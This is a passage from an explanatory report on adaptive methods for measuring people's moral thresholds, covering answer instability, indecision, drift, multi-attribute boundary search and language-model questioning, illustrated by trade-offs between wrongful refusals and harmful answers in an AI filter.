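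Ten participants used cut-offs or other rules that made a feature count only under certain conditions. For example, four counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. An adaptive procedure could easily find a cut-off like that, but another kind of rule has no cut-off for it to find. One participant considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent.

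Other participants gave a feature more or less weight depending on the rest of the comparison. One put more weight on waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. While explaining their reasons, four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One of them first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not count, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some said more information might change their answer.

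The interviews may overstate how unsettled people's views are. Keswani and colleagues took two of the three comparisons from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when asked again, and asking for reasons may itself have led people to change their minds. Many participants felt that weighing features best described their reasoning, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones. This is a reason to infer thresholds from people's choices instead of asking them for a number.

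### "Never at any number"

In the baseline war dilemma, 14% of participants spared every civilian in every scenario. They may have been absolutists, but the highest ratio was seven soldiers per civilian, so someone with a threshold of eight would have given the same answers. The share was 9% when the civilians had supported the war and 36% when the soldiers had volunteered, which suggests that many people's refusal depended on the circumstances. When Ryazanov and colleagues asked people about killing one person to save 100, 20% were not in favour, although this figure includes anyone who chose the neutral midpoint.

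In the refusal example, someone who believes that no number of wrongful refusals could justify a harmful answer will accept every N. For this person, a staircase raises N to 1,024 and stays there, and it will never finish if its stopping rule requires six reversals.

A Bayesian procedure gives a more misleading result. With the settings used earlier (equal starting probabilities and s = 1), it asks about 32, 128, 512, 512 and 1,024 refusals. After five acceptances, it estimates a threshold of about 880, with a standard deviation of 0.47 doublings. If it is set to stop once the standard deviation falls to half a doubling, it stops there, although an ordinary respondent with the same spread would need about 16 questions. The person with no threshold therefore appears to have an unusually precise one. Someone who rejects every N gets an estimate of about 1.2, as if they would trade the two harms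 almost one for one.

The researcher can expose both errors by asking, "Is there any number at which you would change your answer?" The researcher can also ask people who accept everything about a number far outside the range, such as a million refusals. The model can also include the possibility that a person has no limit. If the probability of that starts at 10%, the five acceptances raise it to 79%. For someone who also accepts a million, the accurate result is "no threshold found up to a million" rather than a numerical threshold.

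### A threshold that depends on context

In Guzmán and colleagues' study, 78% of participants gave at least some different answers when the civilians' or soldiers' willingness changed. The fitted formulas imply that, in an all-or-nothing choice, the average participant would switch at about 1.0 soldiers per civilian if the civilians had supported the war, 1.6 in the baseline version and 4.8 if the soldiers had volunteered. Making the soldiers volunteers instead of conscripts therefore triples the threshold, a shift of about 1.6 doublings.

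A staircase or Bayesian procedure that stays within one context can measure the threshold for that context correctly. Errors arise when someone applies the result to another context, or when the procedure mixes contexts in a single run. Suppose a respondent has a threshold of 16 for medical questions and 256 for questions about weapons, with a spread of 1 for each. A single estimate for both would settle at around 64, which is wrong for both. The spread would appear to be about 1.9, making the respondent look less consistent than they are.

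Researchers can test whether a person's threshold depends on context by repeating a question near the estimated threshold with one detail changed, such as who is asking or how serious the harm would be. If the change regularly alters people's answers, researchers need to measure the threshold separately in each context.

### No settled view

A respondent may be sure that 8 wrongful refusals are acceptable and that 512 are not, but have no opinion about the numbers in between. If they have to answer anyway, they may guess. A staircase procedure then moves up and down at random within that range, and the average of its reversals is an arbitrary number in the range.

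A Bayesian procedure with a fixed spread also produces an arbitrary number when someone is guessing. The standard deviation of its estimate keeps shrinking as the person makes more guesses, because the model treats every answer as evidence about a real threshold. If the procedure estimates the spread too, the result is large for both undecided and careless people, so it can't distinguish between them.

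Offering "I can't decide" as a third answer would reveal the zone where respondents are undecided. The researcher could also ask for the largest number the respondent would definitely accept and the smallest they would definitely reject. If the two are far apart, the range is a more accurate result than any single number within it. Asking what further information would settle the matter could also help, since some of the kidney participants were undecided because they lacked information.

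### Judgments that turn back

Acceptance may also fall and then rise again, as with the respondent described earlier who rejects 256 wrongful refusals but accepts 1,024. Direct evidence of such reversals in moral judgment is scarce. One of Ryazanov and colleagues' missile experiments kept the expected number of lives saved constant. Approval for killing four people was 27% when the missile had a 1% chance of hitting the house, 66% at 20%, 45% at 50% and 72% when it was certain to hit. But a different group of only about 40 people rated each version, so the dip may well be due to chance.

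The war dilemma provides limited evidence about individual thresholds. Only about 3% of participants switched between the two extremes, and 47% of those had at least one GARP violation. A violation can occur when someone sacrifices the civilians at a low ratio but spares them at a higher one, but it can also result from a single mistake.

If someone's answer switches and then switches back as the number rises, the result depends on where the procedure starts. Suppose a respondent accepts up to 64 refusals, rejects numbers between 64 and 512, and accepts anything higher. A staircase that starts at 32 settles around 64 and is unlikely to reach 1,024. One that starts at 1,024 stays at the top of the range because the respondent keeps accepting, as it would for someone with no limit. A Bayesian procedure that starts at 32 also settles near 64, and further questions there only make the estimate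 look more certain.

When the estimate settles near 64, the occasional question described earlier, about 1,024 refusals, would reveal the reversal. If a respondent who has rejected 128 refusals accepts 1,024, the researcher should repeat the question later to rule out a slip. If they accept again, asking about a fixed set of levels across the whole range will describe their judgment better than searching for a single switch.

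## What do inconsistent answers near the threshold do to the estimate?

When researchers repeat a moral question, even attentive people often change their answer. If a person's threshold is stable and only the answers vary, the estimate becomes less precise, and asking more questions fixes this. If the threshold itself changes from day to day, a long session gives a precise estimate of that day's threshold, which may be far from the person's usual one.

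### How often people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, and the researchers planned ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six choices in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features to disguise the repetition. They meant three of the six to be easy and three to divide opinion. The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated patient descriptions.

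The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their majority choice. Average stability was about 99% on the easy choices. On the divisive ones, people changed their answers 10–18% of the time according to the results summary, but the averages for the four most divisive choices range from 10% to 14%. Individuals ranged from perfectly stable to evenly split. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on all six choices.

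In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five planned sessions, about two days apart on average. Here the patients differed in up to eight features, and the six repeated choices each appeared twice per session. Depending on the choice, people departed from their majority answer 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and less consistent when the features were evenly divided. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar range from other moral dilemmas, in which 8–20% of participants reversed their view on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

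These percentages understate how often people contradict themselves. Someone who gives their majority answer 86% of the time will give two different answers to 24% of repeated pairs. With six to ten answers per choice, as in the larger study, even a person who tossed a coin every time would depart from their majority answer only 34–38% of the time on average. An instability of 20% is therefore more than half of what random answering would produce.

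Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. Both studies discarded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, answers that went against a person's majority choice took longer than the others. For one of the divisive choices, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that the closer the two patients' total scores were, the less stable the person's answers tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.54 between score gap and stability on the divisive choices). The larger study found the same link between difficulty and instability, but its least stable group answered faster than some steadier participants, so some people may have been inconsistent partly because they deliberated too little.

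### Why a good procedure meets more contradictions

The response curve predicts how often someone will contradict themselves. If the probability of "accept" at some level is p, two independent answers differ when the first is "accept" and the second "reject", or the other way round. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so

P(two answers differ) = 2p(1 − p)

At the threshold, p is one half, so the two answers differ 50% of the time, however small the person's spread. The table gives this rate for three respondents with a threshold of 16 wrongful refusals. The last column averages the rate over all eleven levels from 1 to 1,024, as if each were asked on a fixed list.

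| Spread (s) | At the threshold | One doubling away | Two doublings away | Average over eleven levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 4% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 39% | 21% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 48% | 43% | 36% |

The respondent with s = 1 contradicts themselves on 18% of repeated questions from a fixed list, but on 50% of those from an ideal adaptive session. A researcher who excluded everyone with a rate above 30% would keep this person after the fixed list and exclude them after the adaptive session, although nothing about them had changed. A low rate late in an adaptive session can even be a bad sign, because it can mean the questions are far from the threshold. If this person's answers differed only 21% of the time at that stage, the questions would be about two doublings away.

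A researcher can therefore learn little about a respondent from a raw inconsistency rate without also knowing how far the questions were from the respondent's threshold. The kidney studies repeated the same six choices for everyone, so a choice that was close for one participant was easy for another. Some of the variation in stability must come from this difference.

Repeating an easy question is a better test of carelessness. Someone with s = 1, a threshold of 16 and a lapse rate of 4% would contradict themselves about 4% of the time on a question about 1,024 refusals, while someone clicking at random would do so half the time on any question.

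### When the threshold itself moves

Response noise is random error in answering while the underlying threshold stays fixed, and preference noise is variation in the threshold itself. For a single threshold, the two are indistinguishable if the threshold varies independently from question to question, because both flatten the response curve. A respondent with s = 1 whose threshold varied this way with a standard deviation of one doubling would look like someone with s = 1.2. Reaching a standard error of half a doubling would then take about 23 ideal questions instead of 16.

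The difference matters when the threshold moves slowly, so that all the answers in one sitting share the same shift. Suppose a respondent's threshold varies between days with a standard deviation of d doublings around a long-run average, but stays fixed within each day. With n ideal questions divided evenly over k days, the variance of the estimated average is

d²/k + 4s²/n

Asking more questions shrinks only the second term. For d = 1, s = 1 and 16 questions in total, the typical error depends on the number of sittings as follows.

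| Sittings | Questions per sitting | Error in doublings | Error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.71 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.5 |

Even a thousand questions in one sitting would leave an error of a full doubling, so asking four questions on each of four days is much better than asking 16 on one. The calculation overstates the advantage of short sittings, because a procedure that started from scratch each day would use most of its four questions to find the threshold again. The procedure can instead start from the previous day's estimate, as long as it widens the probability distribution to allow for drift. Otherwise, it will treat answers that differ because the threshold has drifted as contradictions.

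A Bayesian procedure that assumes a fixed threshold understates the error. After 16 ideal questions in one sitting, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings, less than half the true error of 1.12. Retesting on the same day will not reveal this. If people's long-run thresholds have a standard deviation of two doublings, estimates from two 16-question sessions will correlate at 0.95 on the same day and 0.76 on different days. Asking unlimited questions in each session would raise the different-day correlation only to 0.80. The students in the delay-discounting study showed much the same pattern.

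### Do moral thresholds drift?

Boerstler and colleagues looked for drift by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible patient pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73–75%. The researchers also generated answers from a strict rule that never changed, and models fitted to different sessions of those answers agreed on 88–89%. They take the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the generated answers also contained no random errors, so response noise alone could explain the gap. A fairer comparison would simulate people with fixed weights who answer as inconsistently as the real participants.

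The larger study has better evidence. Keswani and colleagues found that models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Response noise alone would not produce this pattern, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). They also trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For the least stable participants, the model's errors increased as participants answered more questions, clearly in three of four tests. Participants becoming more careless could also cause this increase.

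A more direct test compares contradictions within a day with contradictions between days. For the respondent with d = 1 and s = 1, two answers to a question set at their long-run threshold would differ 41% of the time if given on the same day and 50% of the time if given on different days. A researcher would need roughly 270 pairs of each kind for this gap to reach twice its standard error, and so would have to pool many people. Any study that repeats questions both within and between sessions, as the larger kidney study did, can make this comparison.

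Some drift in people's answers may be an improvement. Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by how steady their answers and their fitted weights were. The 147 who were steady on both relied more and more on the feature they cared about most, while the 153 who were unsteady on both kept using many features and changing the weights. The first group may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Their last session best represents their views if they were learning, but their first does if they were tiring. Averaging over sessions is right only when the changes are arbitrary. Choices alone cannot show whether they are, so it would help to ask people which of two conflicting answers they stand by and why.

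People who answer inconsistently are also harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. For a language model (GPT-2) trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points, though that model made more errors for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because if someone gives their minority answer to a question 20% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong about 20% of the time on that question.

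### Simulations of adaptive choice under instability

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested what happens to adaptive questioning when its assumptions fail. They simulated people who choose between two cases, such as two patients, each described by 3 to 15 features. Each simulated person multiplied each feature by a personal weight, added the results and chose the case with the higher total. After 5 to 50 questions, a program fitted weights to the answers and predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons. They simulated 50 people for each setting.

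The researchers compared random questions with two adaptive methods. In the Bayesian method, they asked the question with the largest expected information gain. In the boundary method, they asked about the pair that was hardest to separate under the current fit.

They then broke the assumptions in several ways. In some runs, the person's weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. The person might drop all features but one, start using all of them after relying on one, or switch to entirely new weights. In other runs, the person decided by if-then rules, let one feature affect the importance of another, or used features that the questions left out. To model response noise, they added a random amount to the difference between the two totals. To model preference noise, they drew new weights for every question from around a fixed average.

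| Problem | Bayesian method against random questions | Boundary method against random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change in weights | Won | Won |
| Weights change early, 5 features | Usually won within 10 to 20 questions of the change | Recovered more slowly |
| Weights change at question 20 or 30, 10 features | Often tied or lost | Often tied or lost |
| If-then rules, few features | Tied or lost | Tied or lost |
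| If-then rules, many features | Won narrowly | No clear lead |
| A few interactions between features | Won | Won |
| Many features missing from the questions | Lead shrank towards a tie | Lead shrank towards a tie |
| Response noise | Won, even when noise was strong | Won when noise was weak, otherwise tied |
| Preference noise | Tied at almost every level | Tied at almost every level |

Adaptive methods did worse after a change because they had chosen their questions based on the person's old preferences and were still using those preferences to interpret the answers. A simple version of this problem can occur in the refusal example. Suppose a respondent has answered ten questions about 16 refusals, accepting five times and rejecting five times, when their threshold jumps to 256. With s = 1, the next "accept" moves a Bayesian estimate by only about a fifth of a doubling. A simple staircase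 moves a whole doubling and could reach 256 in four questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving older answers less weight, which would let the Bayesian estimate move faster but make it less precise when the threshold has not changed.

The simulations use the same scale, σ, for both kinds of noise, but preference noise changes the weights, and an error in a weight is multiplied by the difference between the two cases on that feature. If features are spread evenly over their range of 1 to 10, preference noise of σ = 1 disturbs a typical comparison about four times as much as response noise of σ = 1. Adaptive choice may therefore have failed partly because of the amount of noise rather than its type.

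The study tested only simulated people, whose weights were drawn at random and who changed their minds at most once, at a preset point. The results show which problems can cancel the advantage of adaptive choice, but it is still unknown how often real people have those problems. A single value threshold most resembles the settings with few features, where the Bayesian method handled changing weights well but if-then rules badly.

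### Letting people say they can't decide

People sometimes contradict themselves because they have no preference between the options but pick one anyway. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, an indifferent person can choose differently each time and still follow a stable strategy. A procedure that accepts "equally good" or "I can't decide" as an answer can use the indifference as data instead of treating it as error.

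In *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025) borrowed from psychophysics the just-noticeable difference, which is the smallest difference a person can detect. Their method looks for the best settings of a product or machine by asking someone to compare each new sample with the previous one. The model assumes that the person perceives the difference in quality with some random error and answers "equally good" if the perceived difference is smaller than a limit γ. The method estimates γ along with the other unknowns and uses it when choosing the next sample.

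In simulations on seven standard test problems, where 10–34% of random comparisons would have been too close to call, estimating γ, the smallest difference the person could tell apart, gave better average results than fixing it at zero. On one problem, estimating γ reduced the average gap between the final recommendation and the best possible setting from 0.031 to 0.020. Estimating γ began to help when about 10% of comparisons were too close to call. When every answer was definite, an existing method without an indifference option did better, and when 94% of answers were "equally good", no method learned much. The most useful comparisons had a true difference close to γ.

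Three people also used the method to set up a machine that makes plant-based meat. Each made about 30 comparisons and answered "equally good" two to four times. All three were satisfied with the result and failed to improve on it by hand, but the trial did not test the method against any other. Finding the best setting is also a different task from locating a threshold.

The lesson about the edge of the band does carry over. The respondent from the earlier example is sure that 8 wrongful refusals are acceptable and 512 are not, but has no opinion in between. The table assumes that at each of these two levels they give the definite answer half the time and are undecided the other half, with a spread of 1 around each edge. It shows how much information one answer gives about the position of the band if its width is known. In the last column, the respondent has to answer "accept" or "reject"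 and tosses a coin when undecided.

| Question about | "Can't decide" allowed | Forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 64 refusals (middle of the band) | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| 8 or 512 refusals (edges of the band) | 0.25 | 0.085 |

A procedure that forces a choice and assumes an ordinary threshold will settle in the middle of the band, where its questions give almost no information. Reaching a standard error of half a doubling there would take almost 500 questions, compared with 16 if the procedure allowed the third answer and asked at the edges. If the width is unknown, the procedure can treat each edge as a separate threshold and ask 16 ideal questions about each. The result is then a range, from about 8 to about 512.

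*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) simulated the same choice of formats for people who weigh five features. When simulated people had to choose while undecided, they tossed a coin, followed their most important decisive feature or favoured whichever option was most like themselves. The learning program did not account for any of these behaviours, and its estimated weights were off by 14–24% of the largest possible error. On average, its decisions fell short of the best available by at most 2.6% of what was at stake, but its worst decision fell short by 17–39%.

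Allowing an "undecided" answer removed the distortion and made learning faster. At a moderate level of indecision, the total error in the weights (which add up to 1) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. With forced answers, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the program used the correct model of how people chose. Discarding the undecided answers produced the largest error, 0.34, because the remaining answers were unrepresentative. Dropping "don't know" responses before fitting a threshold introduces the same selection bias.

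People do seem to experience this kind of indecision. Flanigan and Si found signs of it, such as hedging or going back and forth, in the transcripts of 18 of the 20 kidney interviews described earlier. Their simulated people reported indecision accurately, but real people may answer "can't decide" to avoid thinking. Offering that option on a few easy questions would expose this, since someone who can't decide whether to accept a single wrongful refusal is probably not trying. The researcher could also follow each "can't decide" with "If you had to choose, which would it be?" and keep both answers.

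### Other safeguards

Repeated questions measure inconsistency, but they are no better than new ones at locating a threshold. They work only if respondents answer afresh each time, so the researcher has to disguise the repeats. In the refusal example, the second question could use 60 refusals instead of 64 and describe a different but equally serious request. Spacing the repeats over several days makes people less likely to remember their answers and also reveals drift.

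Estimating the spread along with the threshold accounts for response noise, but a spread estimated in one sitting doesn't measure changes between days. With several sittings, the researcher can add a second parameter for those changes.

Outliers require a stronger remedy, because one answer far from the threshold can shift a Bayesian procedure's estimate and send its next questions to the wrong place. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, tested this in a search for two hidden signal sources. When some measurements were corrupted, the standard method wasted its measurements and found neither source, while a version that gave less weight to surprising data found both. The robust version could match the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*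 (2026) pursues the same goal by planning for the worst case.

The weighting that Barlas and colleagues mainly use needs measurements on a continuous scale, so it does not apply directly to "accept" and "reject". A simpler option in their framework, which does work for such answers, is to raise the probability of each answer to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule, so that every answer counts for less. With a power of one half, an accidental "accept" at 1,024 refusals increases the odds that the threshold is 1,024 rather than 16 14-fold, instead of 200-fold. Honest answers also count for half as much, so the estimate takes longer to settle. A lapse rate is usually the better choice when slips are the only concern, because it hardly affects answers near the threshold.

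Mixing in random questions protects against a wrong model. If one question in five comes from a random level on the refusal scale, a respondent with s = 1 needs about 18 questions instead of 16 ideal ones. The researcher can then check whether the fitted curve predicts the answers to the random questions. Three or four such answers reveal little about one person, but pooled over a few hundred people they would show whether acceptance falls as the curve predicts.

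Only repeated sessions can correct for drift between days, and they matter most for serious decisions. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single survey good enough when 80–90% stability is acceptable or people's preferences are clear-cut. For grave decisions about difficult cases, they recommend asking the same people again at different times. However, some people don't come back, and those who do may answer more consistently than those who don't.

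### Reporting a band

Reporting the estimate as a single number leaves all of this out. A researcher who has asked 16 ideal questions in one sitting could report three different ranges for the respondent with a threshold of 16 and a spread of 1.

| Range | Wrongful refusals | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error around that day's threshold | 11 to 23 | More questions |
| One standard error around the long-run threshold, if it drifts by one doubling between days | 7 to 35 | More sittings |
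| Levels the person accepts between 75% and 25% of the time | 7 to 34 | Nothing, since it describes the person |

The last two are almost the same here by coincidence, and they call for different responses. The developer can narrow a range that is wide because of drift by asking again next week, but if it is wide because the person wavers, more questions will only confirm that. Suppose the developer is choosing between two filters, one that causes 10 wrongful refusals for each extra harmful answer it prevents and one that causes 30. This person would accept the first about two times in three and the second a little more than one time in four. Their answers favour the first filter, but much less strongly than a reported threshold of 16 would suggest.

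## What changes when many values vary at once, as in training an AI system?

So far, each search has varied only the number of wrongful refusals. A developer also needs to know how the threshold depends on the severity of the harm, the chance that the blocked answer would have caused it, and how strict the filter already is. A respondent might accept 4 wrongful refusals to prevent one insulting answer, 64 to prevent one piece of dangerous medical advice, and more than 1,024 to prevent help with a weapon. These thresholds, plotted against severity, form a line between the combinations the person accepts and those they reject, which becomes a surface with three or more attributes.

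Measuring every combination separately soon takes too many questions. Five levels each of severity, likelihood and strictness make 125 combinations, each with its own threshold, so 16 ideal questions per threshold would total 2,000. The procedure therefore has to use answers about one combination to learn about others. One option is to assume a formula, for example that each step in severity raises the threshold by the same number of doublings. This needs few questions, but the result will be wrong if the person doesn't follow the formula. The other option is a flexible model that assumes only that people answer similar questions similarly.

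### Finding a boundary surface

Level-set estimation means finding where an unknown function lies above or below a chosen level. In the refusal example, the function is the acceptance rate and the level is 50%. A common tool is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a smooth function without assuming a particular formula. It gives every possible question a score f, where zero means an acceptance rate of 50% and higher scores mean higher rates. After each answer, the model updates its estimate of f for every question (µ) and the standard deviation of that estimate (σ). σ is small near questions the person has already answered and large far from them.

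The straddle rule uses these two numbers to choose the next question. It picks the point with the highest value of

1.96σ − |µ|

The result is positive when the 95% range for f includes zero, which means the point could lie on either side of the boundary. The table shows the rule applied to three invented candidates.

| Candidate question | µ | σ | Straddle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the estimated boundary, many similar questions asked | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
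| In a corner of the space, no similar questions asked | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Far from the boundary, many similar questions asked | 2.0 | 0.3 | −1.41 |

The rule picks the corner because so little is known there. That may be a poor choice, since a corner question might combine the mildest harm with the lowest likelihood and the strictest filter, and the answer would provide little information about the combinations a developer is likely to face.

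*Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) compares the straddle rule with look-ahead rules, which calculate how each possible answer would change the model. A local look-ahead rule considers only how much an answer would reveal about the point being asked about. A global rule adds up the effect over the whole space, represented in the paper by 500 scattered points. One global rule picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about which side of the boundary these points lie on. Another picks the question expected to most change the estimated size of the accepted region. Letham and colleagues derived exact formulas for these calculations when answers are yes or no, so a computer can usually choose the next question in under a second.

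Local rules waste questions at the edges of the space. A point at the edge has neighbours on only one side, so the model is less certain about it, and a question there reveals a lot about that point but little about the interior. Yes-or-no answers are also so noisy that one of them barely reduces the uncertainty, so the edge still looks like the best place to ask and the rule keeps selecting it.

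The problem grows with the number of attributes because more of the space lies near an edge. If "near" means within 5% of either end of any attribute's range, the share is 19% with two attributes, 47% with six and 57% with eight. In a test problem with six attributes, Letham and colleagues found that a local rule based on information gain placed 99% of its questions near an edge, compared with 47% for evenly scattered questions. The global version of the same rule placed 80% of its questions there and still did well, so edge questions are not always wasted. They help if their answers also reveal something about the rest of the space.

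Letham and colleagues ran each method 280 times on simulated problems with two, six and eight attributes. Every adaptive rule beat evenly scattered questions on the two-attribute problem, and the straddle rule was among the best. The local information rule did worse than scattered questions with six and eight attributes, and the straddle rule did worse than them with eight. The two global rules described above did well on all three problems.

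The human test supports the same ranking, but it involved only one person. One of the researchers judged 1,000 faint visual patterns that differed in eight properties, such as contrast and size. The team fitted a model to these answers and used it to simulate a respondent for each method. The global rules did best, while the straddle and local rules did not beat scattered questions. No method chose questions for a live person, so the test does not show how people respond to an adaptive session of this kind.

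The eight-attribute problem and the visual task both involved guessing, which keeps the success rate above 50% and makes answers less informative. Value questions don't have this difficulty, but local rules also performed poorly on the six-attribute problem, where the probability ranged from 0 to 1 and the target was 50%, as in the refusal example. A researcher who varies many attributes should therefore use a global rule and compare it with evenly scattered questions, as Letham and colleagues recommend. Few people would answer 1,000 questions about refusals, so for a single respondent it is usually more realistic to vary two or three attributes or to assume a formula.

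### Choosing an option or adjusting one

All these methods ask people to choose between options. A researcher could instead ask the respondent to adjust one of two options until both are equally good. For example, suppose one filter causes 100 wrongful refusals and lets through five harmful answers, while a second lets through only three harmful answers. The respondent sets the number of wrongful refusals at which the second filter would be just as good as the first.

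*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) combined the two formats in a program that looks for the best design when several goals conflict. At each step, the program tests a new design, asks for a choice or asks for an adjustment, whichever has the highest expected benefit for the resources it uses. Testing a design used 5 units, a choice 1 and an adjustment 1.15, since adjustments take people slightly longer. The decision-makers were simulated, and each gave every goal a fixed weight and answered with some random error.

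On the easiest test problems, nearly every method found the best design. For the two harder ones, the table shows the average shortfall from the best design and its standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | WFG4 | WFG9 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing designs only, no questions | 2.43 ± 0.12 | 3.77 ± 0.91 |
| Choices only | 2.24 ± 0.13 | 3.90 ± 1.5 |
| Adjustments only | 2.24 ± 0.13 | 3.90 ± 1.5 |
| QUIVER's mixture | 2.14 ± 0.15 | 2.82 ± 1.4 |

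Burnat reports a 25% improvement on WFG9, but five runs are too few to confirm it. The difference between the mixture and either single format is 1.08, with a standard error of about 0.9 if the runs were independent. The mixture also used only about 36 questions, compared with 347 to 400 for the single-format methods, and spent roughly 92% of its budget on testing designs. Its advantage may come from testing more designs. The two single formats had identical results, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either one.

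A choice gives the most information about a value threshold when the person is indifferent between the options. Burnat also makes the mistake of stating that a choice gives no information when the person is nearly indifferent. The mistake comes from the formula, which multiplies p(1 − p) by the squared difference in value between the options and so gives zero at indifference. The formula measures information about the overall scale of the person's preferences, meaning how strong all of them are relative to the random error. In the refusal example, this scale corresponds to the spread. The table compares the two kinds of information for the respondent with a threshold of 16 and a spread of 1.

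| Wrongful refusals | Information about the threshold | Burnat's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 1,024 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

Anyone who chose questions by the last column would ask about 64 refusals instead of 16 and get less than half as much information about the threshold. Burnat's simulations don't need to measure the overall scale, because the weights always add up to 1 and the program is given the size of the random error. The mistake did not affect the results, since the program doesn't use the formula to choose questions. It correctly chooses pairs that split its current estimates as evenly as possible.

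An adjustment does have the advantage of being informative wherever the threshold lies. If a respondent's adjusted number has a random error with a standard deviation of e doublings, it provides 1/e² units of information, compared with 1/(4s²) for an ideally placed choice. With s = 1, an adjustment is worth four ideal choices if e = 1, and one if e = 2.

This calculation leaves out bias. Adjusted numbers may be far higher than the thresholds implied by choices, as women's direct answers about cancer screening were, and asking more people won't correct this. A sensible compromise is to start with one adjustment, treat it as a rough guide with a wide margin of error, and then use an adaptive procedure to present choices around it.

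### Letting a language model ask the questions

The procedures described so far select from questions that a researcher defined in advance. A language model can write its own questions, which helps when nobody yet knows which attributes matter to a person, but making those questions informative is difficult.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, used expected information gain for this. Their method has four steps:

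- The language model lists hypotheses about the person and discards any that conflict with earlier answers.
- It writes several multiple-choice questions.
- For each question, it estimates how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis.
- The program calculates the expected information gain from these probabilities and asks the best question.

They first tested it on the game 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories. A second language model, which knew the target, answered the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o, a model from 2024, identified the target.

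| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asked for an informative question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Question that splits the hypotheses most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Information gain, inconsistent hypotheses kept | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Across six models, the full method raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over simple prompting. Discarding inconsistent hypotheses was essential, because without this step the model kept proposing women, for example, after being told that the target was a man.

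The second test was closer to measuring values. Choudhury and colleagues wrote 200 profiles of film tastes based on real ratings, and language models played the people described. After up to five questions, the program recommended ten films, and the simulated person rated them. The full method earned higher ratings than simple prompting. A version that chose the question with the least predictable answer did no better than simple prompting. It could ask which ice cream flavour someone likes, for example, and the answer is hard to predict but reveals nothing about films.

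People may cause problems that these simulated respondents did not. The method discards any hypothesis that gives an earlier answer a probability below a cut-off (20% in the 20 Questions tests). In the refusal example, someone with a threshold of 16 and a spread of 1 accepts 64 refusals 12% of the time. With a 20% cut-off, one such answer would permanently eliminate the true threshold, as it would in bisection. Lowering a hypothesis's probability instead of discarding it avoids this.

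*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how an assistant should tailor its answer to someone it knows nothing about. One person may want formal definitions and another humour and everyday examples. The method first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user about five of 15 possible preferences and predicts the rest. Each simulated user cared about only two to four preferences, so a question chosen at random would usually be about one that didn't matter to them.

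The tests covered four subjects, each with 100 problems and 50 simulated users per problem. A language model wrote the tailored answers, and the same model judged how well they suited each user. In the table, 0% is the score for an answer written with no information about the user, and 100% is the score for one written with the complete profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
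|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model, five questions | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning, five questions | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
| Bayesian method, five questions | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

The Bayesian method was best in every subject, but it scored 72–82% before asking any questions, by assuming that everyone has average preferences. The five questions added only 4 to 6 points. Choosing them adaptively rather than at random contributed even less, closing 24% of the remaining gap instead of 21% and needing about one fewer question per user. As in the studies of money and risk, much of the benefit came from the statistical model and did not depend on the order of the questions.

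Average preferences are a good starting point for the style of an answer, where a wrong guess does little harm. For value thresholds, they risk pulling estimates for unusual people towards the majority, as described earlier. Bose and colleagues also warn that correlations learned from a population can reproduce its social biases.

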